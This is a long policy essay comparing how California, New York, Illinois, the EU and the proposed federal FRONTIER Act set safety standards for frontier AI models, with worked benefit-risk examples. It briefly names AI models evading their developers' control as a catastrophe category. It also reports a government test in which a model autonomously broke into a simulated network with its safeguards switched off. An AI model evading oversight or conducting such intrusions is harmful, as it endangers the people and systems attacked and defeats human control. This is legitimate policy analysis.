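In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. The amendments also dropped the planned agency and replaced the auditor's certificate with a yearly audit, whose recommendations a developer could ignore.

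### What the change did to the burden

"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer runs every test its competitors use, hires outside biologists, and still can't tell whether its model would help someone make a weapon. That uncertainty counts against the developer under "reasonable assurance," much as a gap in the data counts against a drug company, but under "reasonable care" the developer can argue that it did what a careful company would have done.

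The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept a stricter rule alongside the duty of care. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the prohibition did not mention care, a developer might have violated it even after taking every sensible precaution. However, a court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known.

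Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and a catastrophe would cause $10 billion of damage. If the safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, it is worth $100 million and leaving it out is negligent. If it lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth only $10 million and leaving it out is not negligent. The outcome can therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, as it did for the NRC's filtered vents.

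SB 1047 would have given courts factors that are easier to examine: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of other companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive," so a developer could not have escaped liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

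The August amendments also limited when the state could seek penalties. Under the June version, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, before any harm occurred. The final bill allowed such penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and based them on the cost of computing power. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says the change prevented the attorney general from suing until harm had occurred or was imminent. This slightly overstates the change, because the state could still have sought an injunction earlier.

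### Arguments over the standard

The AI company Anthropic had pressed for the change in enforcement. In a July letter (Anthropic, 2024), it objected that the state could impose large penalties for failing to provide "reasonable assurance" when researchers were still working out the best ways to test a model. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. It proposed that the state let companies write their own protocols, punish dishonesty about them, and hold a company liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

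Other critics claimed that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could ever be catastrophic. Brookings points out that the definition of "reasonable assurance" expressly rejected such a requirement. It thought the new wording, "reasonable care", would probably lead to less rigorous safety work, and to more legal certainty because courts have applied that standard for centuries.

Anthropic was right that a regulator who doesn't know which tests work may require the wrong ones. But the same ignorance means a developer can follow the best current practice and still release a dangerous model. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because the damage could exceed the company's assets.

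The amendments won over some critics. In an August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," though it still worried about the power to seek injunctions and about auditors having to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Two members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), remained opposed. They argued that standards and evaluations for AI were so undeveloped that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis, and that it would discourage companies from publishing their models for others to use and modify. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and Google and Meta had also expressed concerns.

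### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He did not discuss "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

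The point about small models was sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini, which OpenAI released that same month, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They recommend regulating companies that spend heavily on AI, whatever the size of a particular model.

But the law Newsom signed a year later, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore also leaves out any dangerous small models that SB 1047 would have missed. The two differ more in what they require than in which models and developers they cover.

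### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which came closer to a pure safety standard than the final SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by model conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

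The act did not define "unreasonable" or specify how sure the developer had to be. It required developers to have safeguards and a written protocol, and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no harm had occurred. Developers did not need permission to deploy, so the state would have had to go to court and prove that a risk was unreasonable.

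Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." This criticism of the deployment ban is fair, because a developer could not find out in advance whether it complied. When carmakers made the same complaint about the crash dummy, the court told NHTSA to specify a better test, whereas New York removed the standard.

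### California's SB 53: a promise the developer writes

The rewrite followed California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also report serious incidents and publish information about each new model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

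The law requires a framework to cover particular subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and the steps the developer takes when a model reaches one. It does not set the thresholds or require the steps to be sufficient. For example, a company that promises not to release any model that can materially help an amateur make a biological weapon breaks the law if it releases one, but a company that promises only to "consider additional safeguards" for such a model may release it and still comply.

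The NRC also holds plant owners to their written commitments, but those commitments add to a minimum standard that owners did not write. Without such a minimum, a careful developer that makes specific commitments takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague commitments. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days.

SB 53 still lets the state punish a company for breaking its safety promises, and it lets journalists, customers and investors compare one company's promises with another's. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a voluntary safety policy without breaking any AI-specific law, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether it had. Negligence law also continues to apply, so someone injured by a model could use a weak safety framework as evidence that its developer was careless.

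### What survived in New York

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Instead of banning deployment that creates an unreasonable risk, the new article requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, but no provision requires a particular decision.

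The legislature wrote in its findings that it hoped developers would take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain a law's purpose and don't normally create a duty the state can enforce. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. New York also added duties for developers, who must assess the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and must regularly send summaries of such assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators had strengthened the governor's original proposal, which they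 considered too weak.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, introduced a bill in May 2026 to restore a minimum. It would make the new office set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk," according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill went to committee that month. Under the bill, the legislature would state the level of safety in general terms and an agency would work out the details, as the NRC does for reactors.

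### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It largely follows the California and New York laws, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies one major addition, which is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

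The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit report must evaluate the developer's internal controls and "substantial compliance" with the act. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report. The auditor can see unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which matters because a company may keep the most important details of its framework secret.

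The audit makes it much easier to discover when a developer has broken its commitments, but it does not strengthen those commitments, because the auditor tests companies against "their own standards," in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Under SB 1047, auditors would have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which is a judgment about safety. An Illinois auditor mostly has to establish whether the developer did what it said it would do. That question is easier, and competent auditors should usually agree on the answer.

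### Europe: the developer decides what is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the European system covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

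The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is too much. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025 after independent experts had drafted it, gives developers a procedure for deciding:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
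2. For each of these, it defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept.
3. It tests the model and adds a safety margin, to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that may fail.
4. It proceeds with development or release only if it judges the risks "acceptable." Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

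Suppose a developer measures what share of the steps in planning a dangerous experiment a novice can complete with its model's help. It decides that 40 percent would be unacceptable without further safeguards, and sets a margin of 10 percentage points because its test is imprecise. A model that scores 32 percent falls within that margin, so it needs more safeguards before release. A competitor with a limit of 60 percent and a margin of 5 points could release the same model without adding any. The Code doesn't prescribe the limit or the margin, but both companies would have to justify their choices.

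The developer makes the first decision, as in California. But the Code requires it to reach a conclusion about the risk and act on that conclusion, whereas SB 53 requires it only to describe how it decides and then follow its description. The developer must also send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

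Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must persuade the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission can't fine a company simply for breaking the Code, since the legal duties come from the Act.

Those duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

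The Commission therefore makes the final decision within the EU, subject to the courts, but it is uncertain how far it can replace a developer's judgment with its own. It would have a strong case against a company that set no margin or ignored its own test results. Its case would be harder if a company had carefully justified a limit of 60 percent and the Commission preferred 40, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure.

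### The five questions

| Law | How safe? | How sure? | Who proves it? | Does cost or benefit count? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No set level; "reasonable care" in testing | Developer documents its tests; state proves a violation | Yes, through the word "reasonable" | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk; injunctions |
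| RAISE, as first passed | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Not stated | Developer documents its tests; state proves a violation | Probably, through the word "unreasonable" | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; injunctions |
| SB 53 | As safe as the developer's framework promises | Developer chooses | State proves a violation | Developer chooses | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE, as amended | As safe as the developer's framework promises | Developer chooses | State proves a violation | Developer chooses | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
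| Illinois | As safe as the developer's framework promises | Developer chooses | Auditor reports each year from 2028; state proves a violation | Developer chooses | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Act and Code | Risk must be "acceptable" | Developer sets and justifies a margin | Developer justifies its decision; Commission proves a violation before fining | Measures must be proportionate to the risk; no set method for weighing benefits | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |

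None of these laws tells a developer how to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, which the federal FRONTIER Act would do openly.

The penalties differ even more than the standards. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 53 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be about $300 million. State penalties could add up if a court counted many violations, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises might cost it more than the fine. But only the European Commission has express power to take a frontier model off the market because it considers the risk too high.

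## The FRONTIER Act: a benefit-risk standard for AI models

On July 23, 2026, U.S. House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would judge AI models roughly as the FDA judges drugs. Under the bill, a model would be safe enough if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four cosponsors, two from each party.

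The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft the pair released on June 4. The draft ran to 269 pages, with titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against that provision. The sponsors then cut the draft down to its rules for frontier models and narrowed the limits on states.

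### The June export order

Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a new model, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The company took its two most advanced models offline and restored them on July 1.

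The government was worried about the models' hacking abilities but had never published a standard that the models could pass or fail. The carmakers in *Chrysler*, by contrast, had a published test to challenge. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. He objects that officials improvised with legal powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

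### What counts as a catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls its standard "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets this standard if its safeguards are "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

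- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a model carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $10 million each, the victims would lose $10 billion but no theft would reach the threshold.

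The standard resembles the FDA's benefit-risk judgment but lacks two of its features. A drug company must prove in controlled trials that its drug works before the FDA counts the benefit, whereas the bill counts "anticipated" benefits without specifying who must anticipate them or on what evidence. The FDA also compares a drug with existing treatments. The bill's definition does not mention alternatives, so a developer could count all of a model's benefits even if a safer model would provide most of them.

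The bill doesn't set a required degree of confidence either. An assessor could take "ensure" to mean near-certainty or just a best estimate.

### Three tiers of developer

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
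| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, and register |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) |

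Only very large developers would be assessed against the benefit-risk standard. A large developer's auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, much as in Illinois.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as very large. A research company that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would fall into the lowest tier and would not even have to publish a framework. King would count a company as very large if it passed either threshold. He also objects that the government could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, although better methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation.

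### What the verifier does

An IVO is a private organization licensed to assess a developer's safety practices. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant and revoke the licenses. Each applicant submits a plan describing its tests, metrics and methods. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the benefit-risk standard.

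The IVO gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and covers models that the company uses only internally. The process then runs as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer, listing any weaknesses and the corrective actions it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them.
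3. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report that within seven days. But the Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so it is not a premarket approval system.

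Supporters see private verifiers as a way to build expertise that the government lacks. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing them because the necessary tests don't exist yet, and nobody can tell when a company has tested a system enough to call it safe. This is a good reason to pay for research, but if no adequate tests exist, the Under Secretary can't honestly find that an applicant's plan is adequate. A lenient Under Secretary might license weak methods. A strict one might delay the whole system, because developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license.

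The developer also chooses its own IVO. King expects verifiers to compete on quality, since no developer wants one with a reputation for incompetence. He adds that developers will avoid slow or expensive verifiers, and they may avoid strict ones for the same reason. Bullock warns of such a race to the bottom among auditors in Illinois, and thinks federal licensing could prevent it.

The threat of losing a license would work best if poor assessments soon became obvious, but they might not. Suppose a lax IVO approves ten models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of them will, in which case the IVO's record would look perfect. Injured people could rarely sue the IVO, because the bill gives IVOs immunity unless a plaintiff shows willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

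### What happens to a developer that fails

A very large developer can owe a fine of up to $1 million for each day that it fails to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to its reports, obtain extra assessments when the Under Secretary orders them, or publish the results. It can also owe a fine for a material misrepresentation in its response. None of the subsections that carry the daily fine requires the developer's models to meet the benefit-risk standard.

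Suppose an IVO concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits and recommends taking it off the market. On day 14 the developer answers that it will add a warning to the model's website. On day 21 the IVO issues an opinion that this is inadequate. On day 30 the developer sends that opinion to the government and publishes the redacted report. The developer has met every deadline and owes nothing, whereas a competitor with a much safer model could owe $10 million for filing its paperwork ten days late.

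The government could try to enforce the standard indirectly. Large and very large developers must comply with their own frameworks or face a similar daily fine. A developer that promised in its framework to release only models that meet the standard could therefore be fined if it broke that promise. The Under Secretary must also issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and might use them to require every developer to make that promise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" those requirements. But the section of the bill that imposes the fine has its own list of what a framework must contain, and does not mention the Under Secretary's regulations. A court would have to decide whether the fine covers them, and since *Loper Bright* it would not defer to the agency's view.

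The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." That phrase might cover corrective action by developers, but it appears in a list of rules for IVOs. The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance with the verification section, but that power is of little use if the section contains no duty to meet the standard.

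Bullock found the same gap in the earlier draft. He warned that a developer might hire an auditor, open its records and then do nothing meaningful about the auditor's recommendations. He wanted Congress to write a clear penalty into the statute, because courts have grown skeptical of agencies that stretch general rulemaking powers. The bill as introduced adds deadlines and a power to issue emergency orders, but not that penalty.

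The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail the benefit-risk standard. The IVO keeps its license, however, if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and did its own work properly, and the failure happened because the developer ignored its advice. Even then, the developer owes no fine for the failure.

A negative report would still put pressure on a company. Customers and investors could read the public version, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports. The bill leaves generally applicable state law in place, so someone injured by the model could show a jury that the developer's own verifier had called its safeguards inadequate. Most companies would probably fix the problem rather than take that risk, but a company that was racing a competitor or thought its IVO was wrong might not.

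### How much risk the standard tolerates

Taken literally, the benefit-risk test lets a developer impose a large risk if the benefits are large enough. Suppose a model will produce $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster that kills one million people. At $13 million per life, which is close to the values federal agencies use, the disaster would cost $13 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the probability of disaster is below about 0.4 percent, or 1 in 260 ($50 billion divided by $13 trillion). At that probability, the expected number of deaths is about 3,800.

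| Anticipated benefits | Deaths if the disaster happens | Highest tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 million | 0.04% |
| $50 billion | 1 million | 0.4% |
| $500 billion | 1 million | 4% |
| $13 trillion | 1 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | 100 million | 0.004% |
| $50 billion | 51 | No limit |

The test therefore requires less protection against the same disaster when a model is more valuable. This is worrying because the most useful models will often be the most capable, and so perhaps the most dangerous. The test also barely limits the smallest events that count as catastrophes. Losing 51 lives would cost $663 million at this value, so a model with $50 billion in benefits could cause 75 such incidents and still pass.

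The tolerable probability also depends on what the new model is compared with. If a safer model already on the market could provide $45 billion of the $50 billion in benefits, the new model adds only $5 billion, and the tolerable probability falls to 0.04 percent. The bill leaves the choice of comparison to the IVO.

IVOs could also differ in their estimates of probability. One might put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and approve the safeguards, while another might put it at 1 percent and reject them. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which is right. The NRC faced similar uncertainty over filtered vents, even though it had far more data.

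The bill does not require this calculation. An IVO could give extra weight to very large disasters or insist on a wide margin for uncertainty, and the Under Secretary could license only IVOs that did so. But another IVO could use the simple calculation and defend it by citing the bill's instruction to assessors to consider probability and magnitude.

The standard tolerates some deaths, but that alone is not a good reason to reject it. If the $50 billion came entirely from new medicines, it would represent about 3,800 lives saved at the same value per life. Blocking the model would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as releasing it at the break-even probability. A ban on all catastrophic risk would keep the medicines from those patients and could also block models that help defend computer networks. The more serious problem is that the test sets no upper limit on the risk that benefits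 can justify. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, a plant must provide adequate protection however cheap its electricity is.

### Who gets the benefits

The patients natalizumab endangered also stood to benefit from it. An AI model's benefits would go largely to its developer, investors and paying customers, but a pandemic or power grid failure that it helped cause would also harm people who had never used the model.

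Suppose all one million deaths were among the roughly 340 million Americans. At the break-even probability, each American would have about a 1 in 88,000 chance of dying because of the model. If that risk applied over one year, it would be more than 20 times the limit that the NRC's safety goals set for accidental death near a reactor. At $13 million per life, the risk is valued at about $147 per person.

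If everyone shared the $50 billion equally, each person would also receive $147, and the exchange might look fair. But if half the benefit went to shareholders and the rest to 50 million subscribers, each subscriber would gain $500, while most Americans would bear the same risk and gain nothing. The bill's test treats both distributions alike because it compares only the totals.

Economists often defend such comparisons on the grounds that winners could compensate losers. The bill does not require this compensation, and no developer could pay $13 trillion.

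### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power has a different trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents such a risk. This power covers developers in all three tiers. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but developers below the top tier have no IVO to make that referral.

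The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

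A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed or the company has met the order's conditions.

Anyone who violates an order can owe up to $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine. The criminal penalty, up to 10 years in prison for a willful violation, would probably deter its executives more.

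Courts would have a limited role. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or unlawful. Under this standard, which also applied in *State Farm*, judges would not decide for themselves how dangerous the model was.

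The bill's trigger for suspension is less clear than its procedure. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A model with a small chance of causing a disaster years from now arguably poses a catastrophic risk today, and so meets this definition. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any model with dangerous abilities, including one that an IVO had just approved because of its benefits. A judge might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, that disaster is close, but Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the term as an imminent catastrophe.

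The reverse problem seems more likely. A model could fail the benefit-risk standard by a wide margin without any sign that a disaster was close. Its developer would owe no fine for failing, and if the Secretary accepted the narrower meaning of "imminent," no emergency order would follow.

### One procedure and no other

The bill makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once.

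This responds to the kind of action that Commerce took in June. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received a statement of reasons, the conditions for lifting the order and a right to a hearing. It still might not have reached a court in time, because the June restrictions lasted 19 days, well within the term of one provisional order.

The clause also has a gap, because it applies only when officials act wholly or substantially on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to avoid the procedure could give a different reason for the same restriction, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival. A court could look for the real reason, but judges are often reluctant to question national security claims.

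The Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but states could argue from the word "new" that existing laws survive. The ban has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years.

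The covered subjects do not obviously include a direct ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York passed in 2025 and then repealed. A state might therefore still be able to set a safety standard but no longer be able to demand the documents that would show whether a developer met it.

### Support, criticism and a rival outline

Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws, but King quotes him calling its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." King also quotes Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, calling it "meaningfully better." Rep. Obernolte's office published a statement from Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, who prefers uniform standards to separate rules in fifty states.

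In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane endorsed parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had not previously supported a federal requirement for outside assessments. The largest developers have some reason to like the bill, because it would replace several state laws with one federal system and would not fine them for failing its central test.

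Other groups want more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and safety organizations in asking for mandatory safety standards set by government, not AI companies, and for Congress to let states go further. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first request, since Congress would write the standard and an official would license the people who apply it. But the standard is not mandatory in the ordinary sense if a developer can miss it without penalty, and the bill would stop states from adding certain requirements.

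A weaker proposal appeared in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under current law. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

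On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, says the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." That wording is clearer than the FRONTIER Act's trigger because it refers to the danger itself rather than a "present" risk. The bill would also let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants developers to be able to show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use, which could put more of the burden of proof on them. The announcement does not state how safe a model must be, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

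The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. House leaders referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

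The bill appears to be still pending in early December 2026. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

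## Applying the three standards to an AI model

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026, according to the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Two weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that the model could break into a well-protected computer network without human help. The three clauses below illustrate how the reactor, drug and vehicle standards could apply to that model. None comes from a bill. The "Administrator" in each clause is whichever federal official Congress puts in charge.

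### The December 2026 test

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weak route for a model to find, but this time it planted none, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

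GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards in the public version. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have.

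### An adequate-protection finding

> Illustration A: No developer may deploy a frontier model until the Administrator finds reasonable assurance that the model and its safeguards will provide adequate protection against mass casualties and severe damage to critical infrastructure. The Administrator shall define "adequate protection" by rule, without regard to cost.

The Administrator would have good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerous without its safeguards. OpenAI rated its cyber abilities "Critical," the top level in its own safety policy. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating, particularly on the second ability. In the model's favor, OpenAI launched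 it with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted fewer restrictions.

What the Administrator would lack is a way to get from the model's abilities to the probability of a disaster. An analyst could break the problem into steps, as reactor engineers do. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Assumed figure | What AISI's test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers who try to misuse the model each year | 1,000 | Nothing |
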